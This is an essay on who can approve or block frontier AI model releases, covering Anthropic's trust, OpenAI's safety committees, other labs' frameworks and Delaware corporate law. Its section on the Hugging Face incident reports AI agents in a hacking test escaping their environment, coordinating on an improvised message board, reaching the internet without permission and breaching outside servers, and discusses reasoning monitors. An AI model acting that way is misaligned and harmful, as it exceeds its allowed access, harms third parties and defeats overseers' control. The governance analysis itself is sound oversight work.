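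The criticism fairly describes the trust's powers, which are to choose directors and give advice. It would be weaker if the trustees appointed directors with technical expertise or used their right to call for outside reviews. Their appointees have made up a majority of the board for less than a year, and there is no public record of the trustees opposing a release, removing a director or overruling the founders.

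Anthropic's case for the trust rests on a gap in public benefit corporation law. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the law allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. Stockholders ordinarily elect the directors and can replace those who give up too much profit. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the board instead.

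The company defends the founders' votes on similar grounds. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, in The Straits Times, quotes a draft of the filing in which the company calls the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Outside investors with a majority of the general vote could elect three directors who cared only about returns, and who would need just one of the trust's four directors to win a vote. The founders' control makes that unlikely, but it doesn't protect the mission from a mistake by the founders.

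It may also be better for trustees to work through directors than to have a direct say over releases, because directors have legal rights to inspect the company's records and can weigh a danger against the benefits of a model. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, pressure from staff and investors reversed the decision within five days. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that "stability is a key". She also thought a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic.

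Stability is a drawback when the board is deciding whether to delay one model by a few weeks. On safety issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, but Anthropic's have to balance safety with the stockholders' financial interests, which are large. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month, and has to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months under its existing contracts, mostly for computing. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford to hold back a model. The trust's four directors may lawfully decide either that the delay is worth the money or that it is not.

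## Releases and tests without an effective independent check

Google, Meta and xAI have neither a committee like OpenAI's nor a trust like Anthropic's, and their safety policies leave release decisions to management. OpenAI has also released and tested models without an independent body reviewing the decision first. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because former directors have spoken publicly and Elon Musk's lawsuit has put some of its leaders under oath. Similar episodes at other developers may never have become public.

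### Who decides at Google, Meta and xAI

Google's Frontier Safety Framework comes close to giving internal governance bodies a right to approve some releases. Under the September 2025 version, staff write a safety case for a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, and Google releases the model only after a governance body finds the case adequate. Google also reviews large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The governance bodies that Google named in the February 2025 version include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, whose members are Google's own executives and staff.

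Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, before the framework existed. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-innovation team, overruled reviewers on her own team who had concluded that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited experimental launch. In both accounts, managers decided after reviewers had warned of risks. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's success, the *New York Times* had reported that Google planned a "green lane" to shorten its safety reviews.

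The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework has two main thresholds. Meta does not release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, and it stops developing one that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Staff and outside experts assess the risk, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Meta's Oversight Board has no part in this process. The leadership team has considerable discretion in applying the word "uniquely", because it can consider whether other available tools offer the same help.

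The August 2025 version of xAI's Risk Management Framework relies on numerical limits. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries in xAI's tests. The framework makes "risk owners" on the staff responsible for particular risks but does not give a board committee or an outside body the right to refuse a release.

Independent directors at these companies would also find it hard to resist the people who control the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. The White House Accord calls for board committees but does not require them to have the power to refuse a release.

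Outsiders could also check little about two 2025 models when they were released. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Both companies may have had full internal test results at launch. An independent body with the right to approve releases would have needed those results before it voted, and the company could then have published a summary with the model.

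### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company at the time, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that management had not told the board in advance and that she and her colleagues learned of the launch on Twitter. Three directors, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI and presumably knew beforehand, so her complaint mainly concerns the outside directors.

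Toner was not under oath, but OpenAI did not contradict her on this point in its public reply. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the events of November 2023, wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT began as a research project. It used GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

This is a reasonable answer if the board's job was to review new capabilities, because ChatGPT added few. The release had a large effect because it made the model free and simple to use, which attracted an enormous audience and pushed competitors to release their own chatbots faster. OpenAI's staff had not expected that scale, so they could have honestly classified the launch as minor under a rule that required the board's consent only for major releases.

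No known rule required OpenAI's management to ask the board before the launch, so going ahead without asking was poor communication but probably not a breach of company law.

### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

Some OpenAI releases needed approval from a Deployment Safety Board that the company shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. In October 2023, OpenAI described the board as approving either company's decision to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. This joint board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Its members came from the two companies, so it was not independent of management, although each company could use it to check the other.

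In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had mixed results from an early version of the model into Bing for a small number of users and that the joint board had not reviewed this beforehand. According to Microsoft, the board later approved the tests.

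The missing approval is better established than the other disputed claims about the joint board, because Microsoft conceded the main point. In an account published in March 2025, Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and Altman biographer, writes that nobody told OpenAI's independent directors that Microsoft had skipped the review. One director found out when an employee stopped them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

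Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. This is a journalist's reconstruction of a dispute between people who later fell out, but it illustrates how a director can check management's claims without technical expertise, by asking for a record of each approval.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, was about whether the joint board had to review it. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this.

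The earlier approval of GPT-4 could reasonably be read to cover GPT-4 Turbo, which belonged to the same generation. But GPT-4 Turbo could process much longer documents and had newer training data, which were arguments for a new review. The reported exchange does not establish which view was right or that OpenAI released the model without approval. If Hagey's account is accurate, though, a senior executive had to rely on the chief executive's description of legal advice until she checked it herself.

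In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Sutskever testified that he had sent OpenAI's outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever conceded that some of what he wrote relied on second-hand knowledge. His testimony is strong evidence that the directors received the accusations, but weaker evidence that each was true.

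### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its last resort and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, made up the majority. Four votes would not have been enough at the start of the year, when the board had nine members, but three had since left and the board had not replaced them.

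The dismissal took effect, but the directors could not make it last. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back under a new initial board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

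Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced. He also recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit director could hold that view in good faith if she thought the company had become dangerous, but the board did not hold out long enough to test it.

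The board's dismissal of Altman was not a direct attempt to stop a release. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot see how the firm weighed the disputes about the joint board. Those disputes concerned both trust and safety review, so it is hard to separate the two as explanations for the dismissal.

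### How the Hugging Face tests continued

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, models that use software tools with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) takes these figures from California's complaint. The agents, which were taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking skills, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private material.

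The attack followed several decisions by OpenAI's staff to continue or resume testing. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July problems |
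| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test | Advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity had crashed an internal service | Opened a security incident and began repairs |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses appeared to be fixed | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–18 July | They had not connected the attack to OpenAI, even after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | Let the tests continue |
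| 19–20 July | A security alert led them to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests |
| 21 July | They knew that OpenAI's models were responsible | Disclosed OpenAI's role |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to attribute to a lack of information, because the responders had already connected the activity to the test, though they may have thought it harmless. By the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had more reason for caution, but the people in charge did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Not For Private Gain quotes an employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that at least some staff did not regard the July events as isolated.

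For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their capabilities, and it did not use the system that monitors their reasoning. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own retrospective estimate, and its investigators improved their monitoring techniques with hindsight. In later tests, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

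It is not publicly known whether any of these decisions reached the SSC. The earliest clear reference to its involvement is from 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced a review of the incident under the committee's oversight. The SSC was then overseeing an investigation that ought to examine whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures and whether it had asked.

Not For Private Gain quotes testimony in *Musk v. Altman* by Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he described the for-profit company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition criticises this for leaving out the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark is weak evidence about the SSC's work, but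 it is consistent with the coalition's finding that the nonprofit had no visible staff for safety oversight.

OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that drove most of the attack, so a committee that waits for release decisions would never have considered it. The safety reviews that OpenAI now requires between stages might not have covered it either, since the model could have stayed in research indefinitely. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and in July OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical. The SSC's contract is unpublished and may or may not cover testing.

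CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports California's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Better reporting might have helped if staff missed the signs, but if managers understood and ignored them, the company needed someone with the authority to overrule those managers. OpenAI's account mostly supports the explanation that staff missed the signs. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims.

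Anthropic and Meta had similar but smaller incidents, in which their models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain attributes both to an outside vendor's errors in setting up the test environment. A committee that approves releases is unlikely to review a vendor's configuration. Even an excellent board elected by Anthropic's trustees, or an independent release committee at Meta, might not have heard about the configuration before the test began.

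### What an approval right would have changed

The table sorts these cases by what was missing. A right to approve releases helps most when management would otherwise have no duty to ask for approval, and much less when something else is missing.

| Case | What was missing | Likely effect of an independent approval right over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta and xAI | An independent body with power to refuse | Could stop a release that management favours |
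| ChatGPT | A duty to ask, and information for the outside directors | Notice to the board, but probably no refusal |
| GPT-4 in India | Compliance with a duty to ask, information, and perhaps willingness to act afterwards | Little, unless OpenAI could also cut off access |
| GPT-4 Turbo | An agreed way to decide whether the duty applied | Depends on who interprets the rule |
| Altman's dismissal | Practical power to make a decision last | A less drastic option for the directors |
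| Hugging Face | Information, and a clear duty to ask about tests | None, because OpenAI was not planning a release |

In ChatGPT's case, the outside directors would at least have been able to ask how OpenAI would handle misuse if the product became popular. They would probably still have approved the release, because the underlying model was already available and a refusal would have looked excessive to people who expected a modest research project. The main benefit would have been that the board was better informed over the following year.

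Microsoft ran its tests in India even though an approval right already existed. A second approval right would have been just as easy to bypass if Microsoft could put the model into Bing without OpenAI taking any technical step. The joint board's reported failure to stop the wider release is a separate problem. The board knew about the tests by then and could have objected, but its members worked for the companies that wanted to launch the product. Independent members might have been more willing to refuse.

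In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI could have asked the joint board whether the model needed its review. This would have taken little time if the members agreed that a full review was unnecessary. With a written answer, Murati would also not have had to compare two accounts of the same legal advice.

With a right to approve releases, the 2023 directors could have taken a smaller step than dismissing Altman. They could have delayed GPT-4 Turbo for two weeks while they examined the record of approvals, with Altman still chief executive. Employees would have had less reason to revolt over a short delay than over the loss of their leader and the risk to a share sale. The SSC's later experience gives this argument some support, since its chair testified that management had not resisted its delays. But the 2023 directors believed they could not trust what Altman told them, and delaying one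 model would not have solved that.

A rule would have applied to the Hugging Face tests only if it covered testing. If OpenAI had needed the SSC's consent to resume after the security incident of 5 July, the committee would probably have received a report of a crashed service and a completed repair, because the people who wrote the report did not understand what another team had seen in May. The committee would have had little reason to refuse. It could have done more by reviewing the test plan beforehand and asking why a hacking test with reduced safeguards had no monitoring.

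An independent oversight body could also have asked what the agents were supposed to do if they got stuck. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An outside member could have seen that some agents might keep trying for a long time, even without predicting the attack.

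A part-time committee could not have approved every decision of the kind that responders made on 27 June, but it could have set a default for them in advance. OpenAI has since adopted such a default for the most severe alerts. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test continued until someone decided to stop it. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its August account does not mention a role for the SSC in either decision.

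### Models that management held back

Managers sometimes delay models without an outside body forcing them to. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. But during those months, Microsoft tested an early version with the public in India.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model whose failures existing tests had missed. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts can be accurate. Staff recognised the behaviour and managers acted on it in the first case, but warnings did not reach the people who needed them in the second.

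After the attack, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run, then restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI says its safety work at this time caused significant costs and delays to its research. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns raised by its own researchers. These decisions are evidence that commercial pressure does not always win, but OpenAI made them under unusual public scrutiny. Beaumont notes that the company announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as technology companies faced new pressure over how people could misuse their models.

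Meta provides a similar example, with no known intervention by an independent body. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. His argument has some merit, because a company that finds a fault can fix it without waiting for its competitors to agree.

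Companies choose which delays to announce. They have much less reason to disclose that a manager released a model over an evaluator's objection, so the known cases cannot establish how often management gets these decisions right. Management can also end its own delays whenever it wants. If Meta's safety staff had thought the Muse model needed another month and Zuckerberg had disagreed, the company's 2025 framework would have given no independent body the power to make him wait.

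## When an unapproved decision is void, voidable or only a breach

Where a developer's rules, unlike Meta's, require an independent body's consent, a release without it raises the question of whether the company validly decided to release the model at all. The argument that it did not has four premises:

1. A statute or a document with legal force required the approval.
2. The requirement limited the company's power to act and was more than a promise.
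3. The law treats an act in breach of that limit as void.
4. Nobody has since cured the defect.

If any of these is false, the decision is at most voidable. It may be valid even though someone broke a promise or a contract in making it.

No known court ruling addresses whether a model release is void. Delaware's cases on voidness concern shares, elections of directors, dismissals and contracts, all of which depend on the law for their effect, but a released model keeps working even if a court declares the release decision void. Applying these cases to a release is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one where a court has stated a general rule for corporate acts.

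The difference between void and voidable matters most when somebody objects late. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that a company can ratify a voidable act but not a void one. A voidable act can also survive because the objector waited too long (laches) or went along with it (acquiescence). Larch's chief executive released a model on Monday, and the safety committee approved the release on Friday. If the release was voidable, it had legal effect all week and Friday's vote ratified it. If it was void, Larch had no valid decision to release the model before Friday's vote, which under the traditional rule could authorise only what happened afterward.

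### Where the approval rule stands

Whether a release legally needed approval depends mostly on which document contains the approval rule. The table gives the probable legal position at a Delaware corporation when no statute requires the approval.

| Document | Whom it binds | Who can change it | A release without approval is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Nobody, under company law | Whoever the company chooses | Valid |
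| Board resolution | Officers and staff | The board | Voidable if an officer acted alone, valid if the board decided |
| Contract | The parties | The parties together | Valid, but a breach of contract |
| Bylaw | Directors and officers | The stockholders, and the board if the charter allows | Voidable |
| Charter | Directors, officers and stockholders | The board and the stockholders together | Voidable, with some argument for void |

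The *OpenAI Charter* is an example of a published policy. Despite its name, it is a statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI's for-profit company adopt these principles. According to *Not For Private Gain*, however, the promise would legally bind the company only if its certificate of incorporation contained it, and in November 2025 it did not.

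A board resolution has legal force inside the company. If Larch's board resolves that the chief executive needs the safety committee's consent to release a model, releasing one without that consent exceeds the chief executive's authority, and the board can disown the decision or ratify it. But the resolution does not bind the full board, which can repeal it at the next meeting and approve the release itself.

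Neither party to a contract can normally change it alone. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, contrasts this with a charter, which a company can always amend, even if it needs a very large majority. A contractual approval right may therefore last longer than one in a charter if the other party refuses to give it up. But it has a weaker effect on a release, because the decision normally stands even though the other party can sue for breach.

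Bylaws bind the directors as well as the officers. In *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005), a company gave two days' notice of a special meeting when its bylaws required ten. The Court of Chancery treated the meeting's decisions as voidable, since the company could have made them properly by giving more notice. Releasing a model without a consent the bylaws require is similar, because the company could have asked for that consent first.

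A charter can also incorporate the terms of a stockholder agreement by reference, which makes the terms easier to amend later (Goodwin, 2024). An approval right in the agreement would then have the force of a charter provision, but the parties could weaken it without a full charter amendment.

Some approval rules contain an exception that lets the company act without approval. Goosehead Insurance had agreed that its board needed the founders' consent for mergers, new lines of business and several other decisions. After a stockholder sued, the company and the founders added a clause letting the board proceed without consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it to. The board must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first. With a similar clause, Larch's board might lawfully give a model to hospitals under cyberattack before the safety committee had met.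 OpenAI's unpublished contract with the nonprofit may or may not contain such an exception.

### Whether a company can give the decision away

The approval rule must itself be valid. Requiring approval from a committee of Larch's own directors is consistent with the board's control of the company under section 141(a), but a contract or bylaw that gives an outsider the final decision on releases may conflict with that section.

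The main recent case on this problem concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company. It had signed an agreement requiring its board to get approval from entities controlled by its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision, including the annual budget and the appointment of senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued almost ten years later. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held most of the challenged provisions void, reasoning that a board that needed permission for nearly every important decision was not really a board.

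The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this on 20 January 2026 in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). It held that the provisions were at worst voidable, because the company could have put them in its charter, and that the fund had sued too late. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* describes the ruling as unanimous and explains that the time limit for suing began to run when the company adopted the provisions. The court did not decide whether the provisions were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026), so *Moelis* is not a general endorsement of approval rights held by outsiders.

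The Delaware Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, decided on 7 May 2026. A stockholder had waited more than three years to challenge three consent rights on their face, meaning she claimed they could never operate validly. Nobody had yet used the rights. A challenge to a particular use of a consent right is a different kind of claim, which depends on who did what and when. An investor in Larch who was too late to challenge an outside body's approval right in general might still challenge that body's refusal to approve one model.

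The legislature had meanwhile amended the statute. Since 1 August 2024, section 122(18) has allowed a corporation to give current or prospective stockholders approval rights by contract, despite section 141(a). The corporation must receive something in return that its board considers sufficient, and the contract cannot include anything that would be unlawful in a charter. The amendment did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the courts had to decide the Moelis and BRP cases without it.

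### The company's power and its managers' authority

A company may have the power to release a model even if someone had a legal duty to obtain approval first. Delaware's Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979), a dispute over executives' stock options. Management had allegedly exceeded its authority, and the court held that such an act was only voidable, so a majority of stockholders could ratify it. It classed acts beyond the company's own power as void, along with fraud and gifts or waste of the company's assets.

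Most Delaware charters allow the company to carry on any lawful business, so a company like Larch has the power to release a model. A chief executive who releases one without the committee's consent exceeds their authority, which makes the decision voidable under *Michelson*. A charter can also limit the powers of the corporation itself, and whether it does may depend on the wording. "No officer shall release a model without consent" limits the officers, while "The corporation shall not release a model without consent" can more plausibly be read as a limit on the company's power.

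Even so, the second wording would not automatically make a release void. Under section 124 of the corporation statute, an act is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the capacity or power to perform it. The section instead allows three kinds of lawsuit: a stockholder can sue to stop the act, the corporation can sue the directors or officers responsible for its losses, and the state's attorney general can sue to stop unauthorised business or dissolve the company. Lawmakers wanted people to be able to deal with a company without having to check its charter for limits on its power.

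The argument that an unapproved release is void therefore faces a problem on either reading of the approval rule. If the rule limits only the managers, *Michelson* makes the release voidable. If it limits the company, the release is not invalid for lack of power under section 124. Supporters need another ground, such as a statute or company document that makes acts void for lack of approval, whatever powers the company had.

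### From *Triplex* to *Moelis*

For much of the past century, Delaware courts treated a company's failure to follow steps required by the corporation statute as such a ground. In *Triplex Shoe Co. v. Rice & Hutchins* (1930), the company had issued common shares although its original charter did not state how many it could issue, as the law then required. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the shares were void and that a later charter amendment could not validate them, even though a stockholder had voted such shares at every election for years.

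The result was equally severe in *STAAR Surgical v. Waggoner* (1991). A chief executive had guaranteed his company's debts in exchange for preferred shares, which he later converted into common shares. The board had never formally adopted the resolution creating the preferred shares, so the court held that they were void and that the common shares were therefore void too. Section 124, by then more than twenty years old, did not make the shares valid. It excuses a lack of corporate power, but STAAR had the power to issue the shares and had skipped the required steps.

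The case also shows why judges might hesitate to call a model release void. If the release had no legal effect, somebody could question each later decision that assumed it was valid, such as approving an update or partnering to distribute the model. A court can set aside a voidable release while leaving some of those later decisions in place.

In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that deceiving a director can make a board's decision voidable, but not void. Allegro's board had dismissed the company's founder and chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, at a meeting in November 2012 without warning him. He claimed that his fellow directors had tricked him about its purpose. Because the dismissal was at most voidable, Klaassen lost his right to challenge it by going along with it for months before he sued.

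Suppose Larch's managers hide a failed safety test and the committee votes to approve the release. Under the court's reasoning in *Klaassen*, the approval would probably be effective until someone challenged it. The committee would have to object soon after learning about the test, because it could lose the right to do so if it stayed silent for months.

*Moelis* then changed the test. As Reed Smith summarises it, an act is void only if the challenger shows that the company had no lawful means of accomplishing it, whatever means it chose. Laster, whose own 2024 rulings the Supreme Court had reversed, calls this the doctrine of "hypothetical legal significance" and reads it as a general test for corporate acts. On his reading, *Triplex* and *STAAR* would now be decided differently, since both companies could have issued their shares properly.

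An unapproved release of Larch's model would be voidable under this test, because Larch could have released the same model after obtaining the committee's consent or changing the rule by the proper procedure. Even a refusal by the committee might not make the release void, because the company could still have amended the rule. The answer would be different if the law banned the model outright, since no committee vote could have made its release lawful.

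Laster's reading is persuasive, but other judges don't have to follow all of it. He is a trial judge interpreting the decision that reversed him, and the Supreme Court did not expressly overrule *Triplex* or *STAAR*. *Moelis* also retained a narrow category of void acts. It includes acts that a charter specifically prohibits, if nobody could reasonably infer authority for them, and acts contrary to basic principles of fiduciary law. An opponent of an unapproved release could cite this language, particularly if the approval rule is in the charter. The language is hard to reconcile with the lawful-means test, under which the missing approval would make the release only voidable.

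An opponent could also use a contract-law distinction used in *Moelis*. Courts tend to treat an agreement to do something inherently wrong as void, but an agreement that breaks a regulatory rule is often only voidable. The opponent could argue that releasing a model likely to cause mass deaths is inherently wrong, but that would not show that the missing approval made the release void, because the release would be just as wrong with the committee's approval.

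### LLC agreements that declare unapproved acts void

The strongest precedents for a literal reading of "void" involve limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC's owners set most of its internal rules in an LLC agreement, and Delaware's LLC statute requires courts to give that contract the greatest possible effect.

CompoSecure, which makes metal payment cards, wanted to get out of a sales agreement with CardUX. CompoSecure's LLC agreement contained two relevant approval rules. The first required approval for deals with related parties. CompoSecure had broken this rule, but it ratified the sales agreement by later acting as though it were valid. The second rule declared certain unapproved activities "void and of no force or effect". In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court held that if the second rule covered the sales agreement, no later conduct could make the agreement valid. The trial court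 then found that the rule did not cover it, so CompoSecure remained bound.

Laster traces part of this doctrine to the oral argument in *CompoSecure*. The justices asked whether the word "void" in the LLC agreement would be a "game-changer", and counsel agreed that it would. So the court had little reason to ask whether the agreement's drafters had intended to rule out every later cure.

*Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings* (2023) shows how harsh the rule could be. An owner transferred his interest in an LLC to obtain a loan, although such transfers were void under the LLC agreement. Laster, the trial judge, found that the company had acquiesced in the transfer, which would normally have prevented it from objecting. He thought the company should lose for this reason but held that precedent barred that result. He urged the Supreme Court to change the rule, and it declined.

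The legislature has since removed most of the rule's force. A 2021 amendment to the LLC statute lets the people whose approval was needed ratify a void act or waive the requirement. According to Laster, under a 2025 amendment an agreement can no longer make an act incurably void.

These cases do not apply directly to OpenAI Group PBC or Anthropic, which are corporations. The corporation statute, unlike the LLC statute, has section 124 and its own procedure for ratification, and puts more limits on what founders can write into their governing documents. The LLC cases could matter if a developer released a model through an LLC whose agreement required approval. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI OpCo LLC's agreement contains an approval rule for releases.

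### Ratification

A corporation may now be able to repair even a void act. Sections 204 and 205 of Delaware's corporation statute, in force since 2014, allow companies to validate acts that are void or voidable for lack of proper authorisation. Delaware enacted them after the problems caused by *STAAR* and similar cases.

Under section 204, the board passes a resolution that identifies the act, its date and the missing authorisation. Stockholders must also vote if the act required their vote, and the company must notify them of the ratification. Anyone challenging the ratification in court generally has 120 days to do so. If the procedure succeeds, the act becomes valid from its original date. Section 205 lets the Court of Chancery itself validate or reject an act, after considering factors such as whether the directors believed the act was proper and whom a ruling would harm.

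Laster identifies two limits. The company has to use the procedure, because these sections do not validate an act automatically. The company must also have actually attempted the act, because it cannot invent a past decision and then ratify it. Larch could try to ratify the chief executive's release, but it could not pretend that the committee had voted on Monday. A court might also ask whether one executive's instruction to the engineers was a corporate act at all if the board never considered it.

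If the company's documents required particular directors to approve the original act, section 204 also requires those directors to approve its ratification. Larch's board would therefore probably need the approval of its safety committee's members. The statute is less clear about an approval right held by outsiders, because this requirement refers to directors of the corporation.

A decision that the approving body rejected is harder to validate later than one it was never asked to approve. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), a company went ahead with a financing round after its majority common stockholder had withheld the required consent, and later tried to ratify the financing. The Court of Chancery held that section 204 did not allow the company to validate a transaction the stockholder had deliberately rejected. The legislature amended the section in 2018 to correct part of the court's reasoning,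 but judges can still refuse validation where someone deliberately withheld consent. By analogy, Larch would have a weaker case for validating a release its committee had voted down than one management had mistakenly treated as a minor update.

An oversight body can lose its right to object without a formal vote. In *CompoSecure*, conduct was enough to ratify a breach of the rule on related parties, and in *Klaassen* a few months of cooperation defeated a claim. If Larch's committee learns of an unapproved release and then reviews its monthly safety reports for six months, management can argue that the committee accepted it. The members should record an objection immediately, even if they are still deciding what to do about the model. A body can also explicitly approve a decision afterward, as Microsoft says the joint safety board did for the GPT-4 tests in India. It is unclear, though, whether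 the lack of prior approval was a legal defect in that case.

### OpenAI's contractual approval right

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its approval right from the contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which required this contract, also lists six kinds of act that need the nonprofit's prior written approval. These include changing the for-profit company's stated mission and selling material assets, but not releasing a model. Not For Private Gain cites the company's charter as the source of these protections.

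The contract is probably valid. The nonprofit is a stockholder in the for-profit company, and the restructuring took place more than a year after section 122(18) came into force. If the two organisations had signed a similar contract in early 2024, the Court of Chancery's ruling against Ken Moelis's approval rights would have put its validity in doubt.

If OpenAI released a model without the SSC approval it needed, the company would most likely have breached its contract, but the decision would still be valid. The published terms describe what the company has agreed to do and don't take away its power to release models. This is an inference, because the contract itself is unpublished. If the for-profit company's board has also adopted the rule in a bylaw or resolution, an officer who ignored the SSC would have exceeded their authority, and the decision would be voidable.

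A clause in the contract declaring unapproved releases void would probably add little. *CompoSecure* and *XRI* concerned LLC agreements, which are companies' founding documents. A contract between OpenAI's two organisations is not a founding document, and under *Moelis* the company had an obvious lawful way to release the model, which was to ask the SSC.

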